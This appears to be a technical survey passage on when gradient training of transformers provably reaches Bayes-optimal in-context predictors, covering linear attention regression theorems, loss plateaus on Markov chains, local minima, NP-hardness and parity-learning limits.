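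Even in the limit of infinitely many layers and attention heads, the convergence guarantee in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) depends on the initial weights. The paper proves that gradient-based training converges to a global minimum if the initial loss is small enough and the initial weights meet a further technical condition. An existence theorem does not guarantee that training starts from such weights, because the good weights it describes can be arbitrarily far from the random initial ones.

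## Where gradient descent provably reaches the minimum

For coins with an unknown bias, training provably ends at the posterior predictive if we start with the attention head that computes Laplace's rule, freeze every weight except the marker's attention score s, and train s on fresh sequences. After k heads in n tosses, the attention head predicts (k + c/2)/(n + c), where c = eˢ. This is a weighted average of the observed frequency k/n and 1/2, with weight c/(n + c) on 1/2. The expected log loss is a convex function of that weight, and for every n it is lowest at c = 2. Gradient descent with small steps therefore always moves s towards log 2, and it reaches the Bayes-optimal predictor from any starting value of s.

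In a real network many weights change at once and multiply one another, so the loss is no longer convex. Convergence proofs exist for a few simplified transformers, often trained on linear regression. They typically show that training reaches the lowest loss the architecture allows, which can be well above the loss of the posterior predictive.

### One linear attention layer trained on regression

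The central theorem comes from *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023). Each training sequence has its own hidden weight vector w, with d independent standard normal coordinates. The inputs are normal with mean zero and the same covariance matrix Λ in every sequence, and the labels are yᵢ = w·xᵢ, without noise. The network receives N labelled examples and a new input x, and must predict w·x under squared loss.

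The network is one layer of linear self-attention with two trained matrices. One combines the keys and queries, and the other combines the values with the output projection. Zhang and colleagues train it on the population loss by *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

They choose the starting weights with care. In the value matrix, only the entry that reads the labels is nonzero; call it v. In the key–query matrix, only the d × d block that compares inputs is nonzero; call it U. At the start v equals a small number σ, and U is σ times a random matrix of norm 1 that has no negative eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues prove that the other relevant entries stay at zero throughout training, so the prediction always has the form

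v · ((1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ)ᵀ U x.

Now define the matrix

Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I,

where tr Λ is the sum of the input variances and I is the identity matrix. If σ²√d times the largest eigenvalue of Γ is below 2, gradient flow converges to a global minimum of the population loss, and the product vU converges to Γ⁻¹. Given M examples at test time, the trained network predicts

xᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The predictor averages the products of inputs and their labels and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, Γ⁻¹. This is the gradient step that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand, with Γ⁻¹ in place of a single step size.

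### Why the non-convex loss does no harm

The one-dimensional case with Λ = 1 shows how the proof works. U is then a number, and the predictions depend only on the product p = vU. The expected squared error is

1 − 2p + Γp², with Γ = 1 + 2/N.

For N = 10, the error is lowest at p = 5/6. Both v = 1, U = 5/6 and v = −1, U = −5/6 attain this minimum, but at their midpoint, v = U = 0, the network always predicts zero and has an error of 1. The error is therefore not convex in v and U, because a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient also vanishes at v = U = 0, so training that started there would never move.

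Zhang and colleagues get around this with a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality*,

‖∇L‖² ≥ μ (L − L_min) for some μ > 0,

which means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as exp(−μt), where t is the training time. The argument does not need convexity.

In one dimension, if L is half the squared error, a short calculation gives

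‖∇L‖² = 2Γ (v² + U²) (L − L_min).

The inequality therefore holds on any path that keeps a fixed distance from v = U = 0. The chosen start guarantees such a path. If v and U both begin at σ, they remain equal, and their product follows the logistic growth curve

p(t) = 1 / (Γ + (1/σ² − Γ) exp(−2t)).

With N = 10 and σ = 0.1, the squared error falls from 0.98 to 0.47 at t = 2 and to 0.167 at t = 4, close to its limit of 1/6. The assumption about eigenvalues excludes starting at v = 0.1 and U = −0.1, in which case both would shrink to zero and the error would fall only from 1.02 to 1.

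In higher dimensions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the inequality holds along the whole path from any start they allow, with an explicit μ. This μ can greatly underestimate how fast the loss converges. In the example above, their formula gives μ ≈ 0.024, but near the minimum the excess loss shrinks like exp(−4t). They leave open whether the result extends to more general starting weights, or to stochastic gradient descent with steps of finite size.

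### The limit is not Bayes-optimal

At the minimum, the one-dimensional network with n examples in its context has an expected squared error of 1 − 1/Γ = 2/(n + 2). For n = 10 that is 1/6. The Bayesian predictor makes no error after a single example, because y₁/x₁ equals w. Training used the population loss and reached its minimum, so the estimation and optimisation errors are zero. The whole Bayes gap of 1/6 is therefore approximation error, and neither a different optimiser nor longer training could reduce it.

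The gap grows with the number of dimensions. If the inputs have d independent coordinates of variance 1, the error of the trained layer is d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1). With ten dimensions and ten examples, the error is 5.24, about half the error of 10 from always predicting zero. The Bayesian predictor again makes no error. The trained layer would need 1,089 examples to reduce its error to 0.1.

The length of the training sequences, N, also permanently limits the network's accuracy, because Γ depends on N. A one-dimensional network trained on sequences of ten examples and given M examples at test time has an error of 1/36 + 25/(18M), which never falls below 1/36. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, the error is of order 1/M + 1/N², ignoring factors that depend on the dimension and the covariance.

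They also show that the trained layer's accuracy depends on the scale of the inputs. If every input in a long context is twice as large as in training, the layer's predictions are about four times too large, whereas least squares and the Bayesian predictor still give the right answer. A network can thus be close to the posterior predictive on long contexts from the task distribution but far from it on other contexts.

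Varying the input covariance during training does not fix this. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow still finds a global minimum when Λ is a random diagonal matrix, drawn afresh for each sequence. But the layer still has only one fixed matrix, which has to be a compromise between all the covariances. If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, even with unlimited context the predictions are on average only a third of the correct value. The squared error is a third of what always predicting zero would give, although the context contains everything needed to predict perfectly.

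Larger networks handle changes in input covariance better. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, to which no convergence theorem applies, on regression in 20 dimensions. The transformers trained on varying covariances were more accurate on high-variance inputs than those trained on a fixed covariance, but they were still less accurate than least squares when the test covariances were nine times larger than in training.

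### Theorems about minima and critical points

Two companion papers study the same kind of layer, but their theorems describe the loss function rather than a training run. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, add noise to the labels, so the Bayesian predictor is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance. They first show that the loss equals a constant plus the Bayes gap, which is the expected squared distance between the layer's effective weight vector and the ridge solution. As in the earlier regression example, a linear attention layer cannot reduce that gap to zero.

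Next, they replace the ridge solution in this formula with η Σ yᵢxᵢ, the result of one gradient step. For inputs with independent standard normal coordinates and a suitable η, symmetry gives the new expression the same gradient as the old one at every setting of the weights. The two expressions therefore differ only by a constant and have the same global minimisers. The new distance is zero exactly when the layer takes one gradient step, so the layer takes that step at every global minimum.

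The approximation error remains when the labels are noisy. In one dimension, with noise of variance 1 and ten examples, the best layer predicts the noiseless value with an expected squared error of 3/13, or about 0.231, compared with about 0.108 for the Bayesian predictor. Mahankali and colleagues also consider labels from a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights. Under mild symmetry assumptions, the minimiser still takes one gradient step on a linear regression, so it does not use any structure in the labels that a linear model can't capture.

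Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, independently found the one-layer global minimum that Zhang and colleagues reach by training. For two layers, they restrict the weights to a sparse, symmetric form and the inputs to independent standard normal coordinates. Under these restrictions, there is a global minimum at which the network takes two gradient steps, with a separate step size for each coordinate.

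For more layers, Ahn and colleagues prove a weaker result about *critical points*, the settings of the weights where the gradient of the loss is zero. They consider networks in which each layer takes a gradient step multiplied by some number times Λ⁻¹, and prove that the gradient of the loss can be made arbitrarily small within this family. They do not prove that it is ever exactly zero, that such points minimise the loss, or that training finds them. They also show that the loss can have several critical points.

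Their evidence about training is experimental. They trained a three-layer linear transformer on five-dimensional regression with 20 examples per context, starting from random normal weights and using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The matrices in all the trained layers approached the predicted form, and the loss approached zero, the Bayes-optimal loss here. The network kept the sparse form that the theorem assumes, so the experiment did not test unrestricted training.

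### Convergence with more layers

Repeating the gradient step can reduce the approximation error. In the one-dimensional case with ten examples, two steps with the best shared step size lower the error from 0.167 to 0.066. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) studies the training of networks that apply the same linear attention layer several times. Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, say it shows that gradient flow trains the loop to take several gradient steps, each multiplied by a fixed matrix, when the tasks share one input covariance.

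Barnfield and colleagues study covariances that vary from task to task. Each input combines two kinds of data, such as an image and its caption. Both are noisy measurements of one hidden number, which also determines the label. The two are stacked into one vector with covariance I + mmᵀ, where the vector m is different for each task. A single attention layer fails on almost every task, even with unlimited context, because no fixed matrix inverts all these covariances. Barnfield and colleagues prove this for linear attention and for softmax attention with any finite number of heads.

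Their remedy is a stack of layers that computes the inverse from the context. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the L inputs in the context, and F a matrix of the same shape that starts at zero. Each layer changes F to

F + α (X − (1/L) XXᵀF).

This is Richardson iteration, the method that Kang and colleagues used to construct a Gaussian process predictor. With a suitable α, F approaches the context's inverse covariance matrix times X. A final attention layer then uses F to make the prediction.

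Barnfield and colleagues train only α and prove that gradient flow converges. For deep networks, the limit is close to 2/(2 + a + b), where a and b are the smallest and largest possible values of ‖m‖². If ‖m‖² ranges from 1 to 3, α approaches 1/3, and each layer leaves at most a third of the remaining error. In a second version, they train the coefficients of the two terms separately. The initial coefficients then have to lie in a particular range, with one set to its best value given the other. At a fixed depth, they prove only that training reaches a critical point, but as the depth grows, every critical point it could reach approaches the optimal one.

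The title calls this network "provably optimal", but the standard is looser than Bayes-optimality as defined at the beginning. The network has to match the best predictor for someone who already knows the task, and only as the context length and the depth go to infinity. The training loss also assumes infinitely long contexts. The observed frequency k/n would be optimal for coins by this standard because it converges to the true bias, even though its expected log loss after one toss is infinite. The single layer of Zhang and colleagues also meets this standard if the training contexts grow too, because 2/(n + 2) goes to zero. Neither result shows that training finds the posterior predictive for a context of ten examples.

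The convergence theorem of Barboni and colleagues for infinitely deep and wide transformers, described earlier, is only a local guarantee.

### Tasks that drift

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, let the regression weights change within a sequence according to wᵢ = γwᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ, with random shocks eᵢ, so older examples become less relevant. Their network is a gated linear attention layer, which multiplies its memory of the past by a forgetting factor λ at every step. They analyse gradient flow on the population loss, from the same kind of initialisation as Zhang and colleagues, and find lower training and test errors than for ordinary linear attention. The factor λ is a single number for the whole layer, and gradient flow does not change it.

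Forgetting closes only part of the gap to the Bayesian predictor. In the one-dimensional case with γ = 0.9, shocks that keep the variance of the weights at 1, and a very long context, ordinary linear attention averages over so many outdated examples that its error approaches 1, no better than predicting zero. A gated layer can lower the error to 0.53 at best, with a forgetting factor of about 0.71. The Bayesian predictor has an error of only 0.19. It divides the last label by the last input to get the current weight and then multiplies by γ, but the gated layer cannot perform that division.

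### Classification

For classification, Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, prove a result that needs neither infinite data nor a special start. In each task, the inputs form two clusters with opposite centres μ and −μ, and the label tells which cluster an input comes from. The centres lie on a sphere of radius R in a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, and the subspace is the same for all tasks. The network outputs

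((1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ)ᵀ W x

and trains only the matrix W. The output is linear in W, so the logistic loss is convex.

If some W classifies all the training queries correctly, gradient descent with a small enough step size converges in direction to the *maximum-margin* solution, the W of a given size that classifies them by the widest margin. Magen and Vardi prove that, after enough training tasks, the network needs about k/R⁴ examples to classify a new task with a small constant error. Even a learner that knows the subspace needs about that many, so the number of examples the network needs is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Without knowing the subspace, a learner needs about d/R⁴.

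The architecture can represent the best possible classifier exactly. If Π is the projection onto the shared subspace, symmetry implies that the more probable label for x is the sign of (Σ yᵢxᵢ)ᵀΠx, which is what the layer computes with W = Π. But when W classifies every training query correctly, scaling it up always lowers the training loss, so gradient descent makes W grow without limit, and the probabilities from the logistic function approach 0 and 1. Because the two clusters overlap, the network will sometimes be wrong on new tasks, so its expected log loss there, and therefore its Bayes gap, grows without limit as the training loss approaches its minimum.

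Zhang and Cao (2026) prove convergence for softmax attention in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*. They train the layer to imitate a teacher rather than to predict labels. The teacher takes one gradient step on a loss computed from the labelled examples in the context. All the trained weights start at zero. The linear layer above would get stuck there, but softmax gives every example equal weight when the scores are zero, so the gradient is not zero.

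During training, the matrices keep a form with only two free numbers. Zhang and Cao prove another Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality and conclude that these numbers converge exponentially fast, provided the number of examples is at least of order d² and the step size is small. The trained layer takes a *normalised* gradient step, which divides the gradient by the current loss, even though the teacher takes an ordinary one. They stack copies of the layer into a loop only after training. The loop's output approaches the maximum-margin classifier for the examples in the context.

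That classifier learns from nearly as few examples as possible, but it is not the Bayesian one. Suppose the true boundary is a line through the origin in a random direction, and the context contains the points (1, 0) and (0, 3), both with label +1. Every weight vector in the upper-right quadrant fits these labels, and all directions in that quadrant are equally probable. For the new point (−1, 2), 70% of these directions give +1, so the Bayesian classifier predicts +1. The maximum-margin weight vector is proportional to (3, 1), because that direction gives the two context points equal margins, and it predicts −1.

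The table compares the conditions of these theorems.

| Theorem | Architecture | Task | Start | Trained parameters | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | one linear attention layer | noiseless linear regression | small, mostly zero, no negative eigenvalues | key–query and value matrices | global minimum: one gradient step times a fixed matrix |
| Magen and Vardi | one linear attention layer | two Gaussian clusters, finitely many tasks | any | one matrix | maximum-margin solution, in direction |
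| Qin and colleagues | one gated linear attention layer | regression with drifting weights | as in Zhang and colleagues | key–query and value matrices | lower error than without the gate |
| Zhang and Cao | one softmax layer, looped after training | imitating a gradient step for classification | zero | key–query and value matrices, which reduce to two numbers | a normalised gradient step |
| Barnfield and colleagues, first version | deep linear cross-attention | two kinds of data with one hidden cause | no condition stated | one number | best predictor for a known task, at infinite depth and context |
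| Barnfield and colleagues, second version | deep linear cross-attention | two kinds of data with one hidden cause | restricted range, one number set to its best value | two numbers | best predictor for a known task, at infinite depth and context |

### What the proofs assume

Most of these proofs reduce the network to a problem with very few variables. In some, the researchers fix most of the weights. In others, including those by Zhang and colleagues and by Zhang and Cao, the weights start in a special form that symmetry preserves during training. Ordinary random starting weights do not have this form. The convex model of Magen and Vardi avoids this problem, but only because it trains a single matrix.

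Every theorem in the table except Magen and Vardi's also assumes unlimited training data, and Barnfield and colleagues assume unlimited context as well. Some proofs split training into stages. Zhang and Cao train one layer before stacking it, and Magen and Vardi describe a theorem by Oko and colleagues in which gradient descent first trains a feed-forward layer and an exact minimisation then sets the attention weights. Huang and colleagues prove convergence for one layer of softmax attention on regression, but Zhang and Cao say that the proof needs a strong assumption about the training strategy.

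Ahn and colleagues defend the simplified setting with experiments from a separate paper, in which common optimisers behaved similarly on shallow linear transformers learning regression and on practical transformers learning language. This similarity is a reason to expect insights about optimisation to carry over to practical transformers, but the theorems still cover only the simplified setting.

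None of these theorems covers a standard transformer, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, when stochastic gradient descent trains all the weights together from ordinary random values. None covers recurrent networks or networks that learn to predict discrete sequences under log loss. Only the coin example, which has a single trained weight, shows that training reaches the posterior predictive itself at a finite context length.

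## Why there is no general guarantee: plateaus, stationary points and hardness

When a transformer learns to predict sequences in context, its loss often plateaus well above the Bayes-optimal value for much of the run, then drops abruptly. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* using Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. They used chains with two or three symbols and drew a new table of transition probabilities uniformly at random for each training sequence.

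The Bayesian answer is to apply Laplace's rule separately to each current symbol. With k symbols, if the current symbol has been followed by another symbol N times so far, and c of those times by j, the predicted probability of j is (c + 1)/(N + k). After 0101010, all three earlier 0s were followed by a 1, so the predicted probability of 1 is 4/5. The formula ignores a little information in the first symbol, but this hardly matters in long sequences. This is called a *bigram* predictor because it counts pairs of symbols. A *unigram* predictor only counts how often each symbol has occurred, and here it would give 1 a probability of about 3/7.

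Edelman and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers. Its loss quickly fell to the unigram level, improved only slightly for a long time, and then dropped close to the Bayes-optimal level. During the plateau, the network's predictions were much closer to the unigram predictor's than to the bigram predictor's. For two-symbol chains and long contexts, the unigram predictor has an average loss of about 0.81 bits per symbol, and the Bayesian predictor about 0.69. A run that stopped on the plateau would therefore have a Bayes gap of about 0.12 bits per symbol, although the same architecture can nearly reach the Bayes-optimal loss.

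When the next symbol depended on the previous two, the loss went through four stages: uniform predictions, unigrams, bigrams and finally trigrams.

The network needs two parts that work together to count pairs. In the first layer, each position copies the symbol before it. In the second, the current position attends to the positions whose copied symbol matches its own symbol, and so finds what followed that symbol earlier. In a simplified model, Edelman and colleagues calculated that the first gradient step already pushes the second layer towards this matching, but pushes the first layer mostly towards attending to the current position instead of the previous one. The first layer gets a useful signal only at the second step, once the second layer has begun to match.

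The unigram solution seems to slow learning of the bigram solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains where symbol frequencies carry no information, the networks learned the bigram solution much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

### Why the gradient nearly vanishes on a plateau

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateaus through the gradient of the population loss. Let q(x | h) be the network's probability for the symbol x after the history h, and p(x | τ, h) the true probability under the hidden task τ. With natural logarithms, the derivative of the expected log loss with respect to a weight w is

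∂L/∂w = E Σₓ [q(x | h) − p(x | τ, h)] · ∂ log q(x | h)/∂w.

The first factor is the *residual*, the error in the prediction. The second is the *score*, which measures how strongly the weight affects the prediction. Including the term with q changes nothing, because the probabilities always sum to one and therefore Σ q · ∂ log q/∂w = 0.

Suppose the score depends only on the task and the last few symbols of the history. We can then average the residual over all histories with the same task and ending. This replaces p(x | τ, h) with the probability of x given only the task and that ending. If the network predicts exactly this probability, the averaged residual is zero for every ending, and so is the gradient.

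For example, a two-symbol chain that switches with probability 0.1 at every step produces a 1 with probability 0.1 after a 0 and 0.9 after a 1. A unigram predictor gives 0.5 in both cases, so its residuals are +0.4 and −0.4. The two cases are equally common, so if the score is the same in both, their contributions to the gradient cancel. To first order, no change in the weights then lowers the loss, even though every prediction is wrong.

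Varre and colleagues construct weights that do make the score independent of the older symbols. In their simplified two-layer transformer, each first-layer head copies the symbol a fixed distance back, and the second layer compares the copied histories. To obtain a k-gram predictor, which uses only the last k − 1 symbols, they switch off the heads that copy from further back. A switched-off head outputs zero, and the second-layer weights that act on its output are also zero. Changing only the head or only those weights has no effect, just as changing only v or only U had no effect at v = U = 0 in the linear attention layer.

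The gradient vanishes only in a limit. Let T be the sequence length and c the scale of the attention weights. Up to constants, the norm of the gradient is at most

√c · E‖estimated − true k-gram probabilities‖² + T√c · e⁻ᶜ.

The first term arises because the network has to estimate the probabilities from a finite context, and the second because softmax attention with finite weights gives every position some attention. The mean squared error of an estimated frequency is of order 1/T, so if c grows in proportion to T, the bound falls like 1/√T. (Varre and colleagues give an exponential rate for the first term, which is too fast for a mean squared error, but the bound goes to zero either way.) For finite T and c, the k-gram solutions are therefore *near-stationary points*, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss is not minimal.

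The theorem describes the loss at particular weights, but it does not show whether training reaches them or how long it would stay there. For that, Varre and colleagues rely on an experiment with five symbols, sequences of length 32 and two first-layer heads, in which each symbol depended on the previous two. On the first plateau, both heads spread their attention evenly over the past. On the next, both attended to the previous symbol. One head then shifted to the symbol before that, and the loss fell again.

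### How long training stays on a plateau

A point where the gradient is zero can be a *saddle*, from which the loss falls in some directions, or a *local minimum*, where no small step lowers the loss. Training can leave a saddle, but this can take a long time. In the one-dimensional linear attention example, with both weights starting at σ, their product reaches half its final value at time 2.2 for σ = 0.1 and at time 6.8 for σ = 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in σ adds only about 2.3. If progress depends on a product of three small weights instead of two, each weight u grows at a rate proportional to u², and the escape time is proportional to 1/σ, so a tenfold reduction in σ makes the escape take ten times as long.

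The two-weight example is a *strict* saddle, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some direction, but the three-weight example is not. The survey *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites proofs that noise lets gradient methods leave strict saddles efficiently, but adds that time spent near a saddle can still make up most of the training time.

A network's weights can keep improving while its loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sums of neighbouring pairs, modulo 17. The network learned the first output early, since it was a copy of the first number, but the loss on the other outputs stayed high. During this plateau, the share of attention on the correct positions was already rising. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those positions by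 ten, training converged faster, and when they reduced it, the plateau lasted longer. Starting with the final attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but starting with the final feed-forward weights did not. These tasks have no hidden parameter to infer, so the result concerns how attention learns in general.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds a matching loss shape in a model of in-context learning with only two free parameters. One sets how strongly the first layer favours the previous symbol, and the other sets how strongly the second layer favours matches. The loss is nearly flat when both are close to zero, drops sharply when both are around one, and is flat again beyond that. The calculation assumes the remaining weights are always at their best values.

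Longer contexts can prolong the initial plateau in the loss. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained transformers to predict cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by a fixed local rule. Lengthening very short contexts at first shortened the plateau because the network had more information, but beyond some length the plateau grew. In the hardest settings, the loss did not begin to fall within the 10,000 steps of training. It is impossible to tell from such a run whether the network was permanently stuck or would have improved with more training.

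### Minima that trap training

Some networks have local minima that gradient descent cannot leave. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proved this for a one-layer transformer trained on a single two-symbol Markov chain. This problem is simpler than in-context learning because the chain is fixed, so there is no hidden task and the Bayes-optimal prediction is the chain's transition probability.

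Let p be the probability of switching from 0 to 1, and q the probability of switching from 1 to 0. Makkuva and colleagues consider *weight tying*, a common practice in which the network uses the same vector to encode input symbols and to turn its internal state into a prediction. For every p and q, some weights give the correct probabilities for the next symbol. If p + q is greater than 1, the loss also has a local minimum where the network ignores its input and always predicts the long-run frequency of each symbol.

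A version with two main weights, e and w, shows why. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, reduce the network to this form after observing that training produces weight matrices with a very simple structure. If the current symbol is x, the log-odds that the next symbol is 1 are a constant plus

e²(1 + 2w|w|) · x.

The correct coefficient of x is log[(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)], which is negative when p + q > 1 because the chain then tends to alternate. But when w is small, the network's coefficient is positive unless e = 0, so any small change in e from 0 makes the network predict repetitions and increases the loss. The network can predict alternation only if w < −1/√2. When e = 0, the loss is the same for every w, so the gradient does not move w towards that region from the local minimum.

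For p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the loss is 0.961 bits per symbol at the local minimum and 0.893 at the global minimum. For p = q = 0.9, the two losses differ by 0.531 bits per symbol.

Makkuva and colleagues prove that gradient flow from small random weights ends at the local minimum with high probability when p + q > 1, and at the global minimum when p + q < 1. The proof covers the two-weight version, with the constant set to its best value throughout. In an experiment on the full one-layer network with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, training from the usual small random weights also reached the unigram loss, while training from w = −1 and e = 0.5 reached the optimal loss.

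Small changes to the architecture remove this local minimum. When Makkuva and colleagues untied the weights, it became a saddle point, and training reached the global minimum in their experiments. Networks with two or more layers plateaued at the unigram loss before improving further.

Greater depth did not help with a second-order chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one two places back. With full attention over long sequences, networks of every depth predicted the long-run frequencies, even after an extensive search over training settings. When Makkuva and colleagues limited attention to about the last 50 symbols, a single-layer network learned the correct probabilities, but deeper networks needed even shorter windows. Makkuva and colleagues describe the failures as bad local minima, but their theorem covers only first-order chains, and a plateau longer than the training run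 would give the same result. The trigram networks of Edelman and colleagues learned to look two symbols back with contexts of 200 symbols, so second-order dependence alone does not prevent learning.

### When finding the optimal weights is NP-hard

Even an exact formula for the best predictor may not help to find the weights. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies one layer of linear self-attention under squared loss. Each prompt contains several complete chains with the same hidden transition probabilities, and the network must predict the last state of another such chain from its first d states.

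The prediction depends only on a weight vector b and a weight matrix A, through products of an entry of b and an entry of A. If we treat these products, or sums of two of them, as independent variables X, the loss becomes strictly convex, and Ding and colleagues give a formula for its unique minimum. To return to the original network, we have to find b and A that produce the minimizing X.

For d = 1 the equations are

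b₁A₁ = X₁, b₁A₂ + b₂A₁ = X₂, b₂A₂ = X₃.

If X = (1, 3, 2), then b = (1, 1) and A = (1, 2) is a solution. If X = (1, 0, 1), there is no real solution, because with b₁ = A₁ = 1, b₂ and A₂ would have to sum to 0 and have a product of 1. For d = 10, there are 660 equations for 121 weights. Ding and colleagues prove that solving such equations is NP-hard in general as d grows. They also give an example with longer chains in which no weights realise the optimum, so part of the loss is approximation error.

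The optimum in X is not the posterior predictive either, because, as in linear regression, the layer can only compute polynomials.

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. This rules out a guarantee that gradient descent will always find the weights in polynomially many steps, because each step takes only polynomial time. But a task distribution gives only one instance for each d, and that instance may be easy. Ding and colleagues prove hardness by encoding a hard geometric problem in the equations, and the data that people train on need not produce such equations.

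Training also does not need to solve the equations exactly, since weights with almost the same loss are enough, and a larger network may reach that loss more easily. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, one layer did little better than guessing, but accuracy rose sharply with two and three layers. Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that finding the weights with the lowest training loss is NP-hard for neural networks in general, yet training them often works well.

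### A task distribution with almost no gradient signal

Parity learning is a stronger case against a universal guarantee. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studies the task of predicting whether a secret subset of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The paper considers ordinary supervised learning, but its theorem also applies to the following in-context problem, constructed for this report as an illustration.

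In the following task distribution, a secret subset S of the d bit positions stays fixed throughout training. Each sequence has its own random sign, which is the hidden task, and two random strings of d bits. A string's label is the sign if the string has an even number of ones in S, and the opposite sign if it has an odd number. The network receives the first string, its label and the second string, and must predict the second string's label.

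Suppose S consists of positions 1 and 3, and the strings are 101 and 110. The first string has two ones in S, so if its label is −1, the sign must be −1. The second string has only one, so its label is +1. In general, one example reveals the sign, and the second label equals the first if the strings differ at an even number of positions in S, and is its opposite otherwise. The posterior predictive therefore assigns probability 1 to the correct second label, and the Bayes-optimal loss on it is zero.

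A small network can compute this prediction. For d = 30, it only needs the parity of at most 61 bits, and one hidden layer of about 60 units is enough for that. The data are also sufficient, because each sequence gives one linear equation about S modulo 2, so slightly more than 30 sequences usually determine S. The first three premises of the argument for Bayes-optimality therefore hold, and only the optimiser can fail. But in the cryptographic example, no network of moderate size could compute the posterior predictive.

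The theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concerns the gradient of the population loss at any fixed weights. Let G² be a bound on the mean squared size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. If S is drawn at random from all 2ᵈ subsets, the variance of the gradient is at most

G²/2ᵈ.

This holds for squared loss, and also for log loss if the network outputs log-odds. The gradient depends on S only through the correlation between the correct prediction and certain functions computed by the network. The correct predictions for different subsets are uncorrelated, so a function's squared correlations with all 2ᵈ of them add up to at most its mean square, and their average is tiny. Predicting the rest of the sequence gives no further information about S, because the bits and the first label are fair coin tosses whatever S is.

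For d = 30, the variance is at most about a billionth of G², so the gradient typically differs between subsets by at most about G/33,000. If the errors in the gradient are much larger than this, training follows almost the same path for nearly every S, so it ends at nearly the same weights, which can be right for only a few subsets. A network that gives both labels a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit on the second label, and all of that loss is Bayes gap.

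Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network on ordinary parities, using one hidden layer of 10d units, which is more than enough to represent them. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

### Ways around the parity bound

The variance bound alone does not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails. With batches of B sequences, the random error in the gradient is of order G/√B, so the average signal would exceed this error only with about a billion sequences per batch. But the gradient from a single sequence also contains information about S that averaging removes. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs.

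Abbe and Sandon prove that training can exploit this information. They construct initial weights that make a polynomial-size network imitate any efficient learning algorithm when trained on one example at a time. Such a network can learn parities even with a small amount of noise in the updates. The initial weights do not depend on the secret subset, but they are very different from ordinary random weights because they in effect encode a learning program.

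With full gradients or very large batches, even tiny errors in the gradients can prevent learning. For parities over n bits, Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent on a network of polynomial size does essentially no better than guessing if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps and the noise in each step has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10), with similar limits on step and gradient size. This holds for any initial weights once n is large enough. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that full-batch gradient descent can match any method that learns from samples if the gradients are precise enough, and that the required precision depends only linearly on the sample size.

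Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from ordinary random starting weights fails, even without added noise, when the target has almost no correlation with the functions that random networks compute.

In practice, most task distributions offer partial solutions that lower the loss. Parities do not, because the parity over all but one of the positions in S is uncorrelated with the label. On Markov chains, using symbol frequencies lowers the loss, and using pairs lowers it further. Parities over small secret subsets are also much easier to learn. There are only 4,060 subsets of three positions out of 30, so the gradient differs far more between them. But partial solutions do not always speed up training, since the unigram solution seems to delay the bigram one.

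Making the network larger can remove traps, as it did when Makkuva and colleagues untied the weights, but it cannot supply information that the gradient lacks. The variance bound holds for every architecture and depends on network size only through G. Even when the gradient does carry the needed information, extra width may do little to shorten a plateau. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) finds that, for networks trained to imitate a smaller network of the same kind, the escape time depends mainly on the complexity of the target and only weakly on the width of the learner.

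Changing the training data can help much more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on sets of images of lines, where the label was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. Networks trained to predict each line's slope as well as the parity learned much faster than networks trained on the parity alone. When the sets were large, the parity-only networks made no progress. Edelman and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, two gradient steps reach the bigram solution if the second step uses chains chosen to be more informative.

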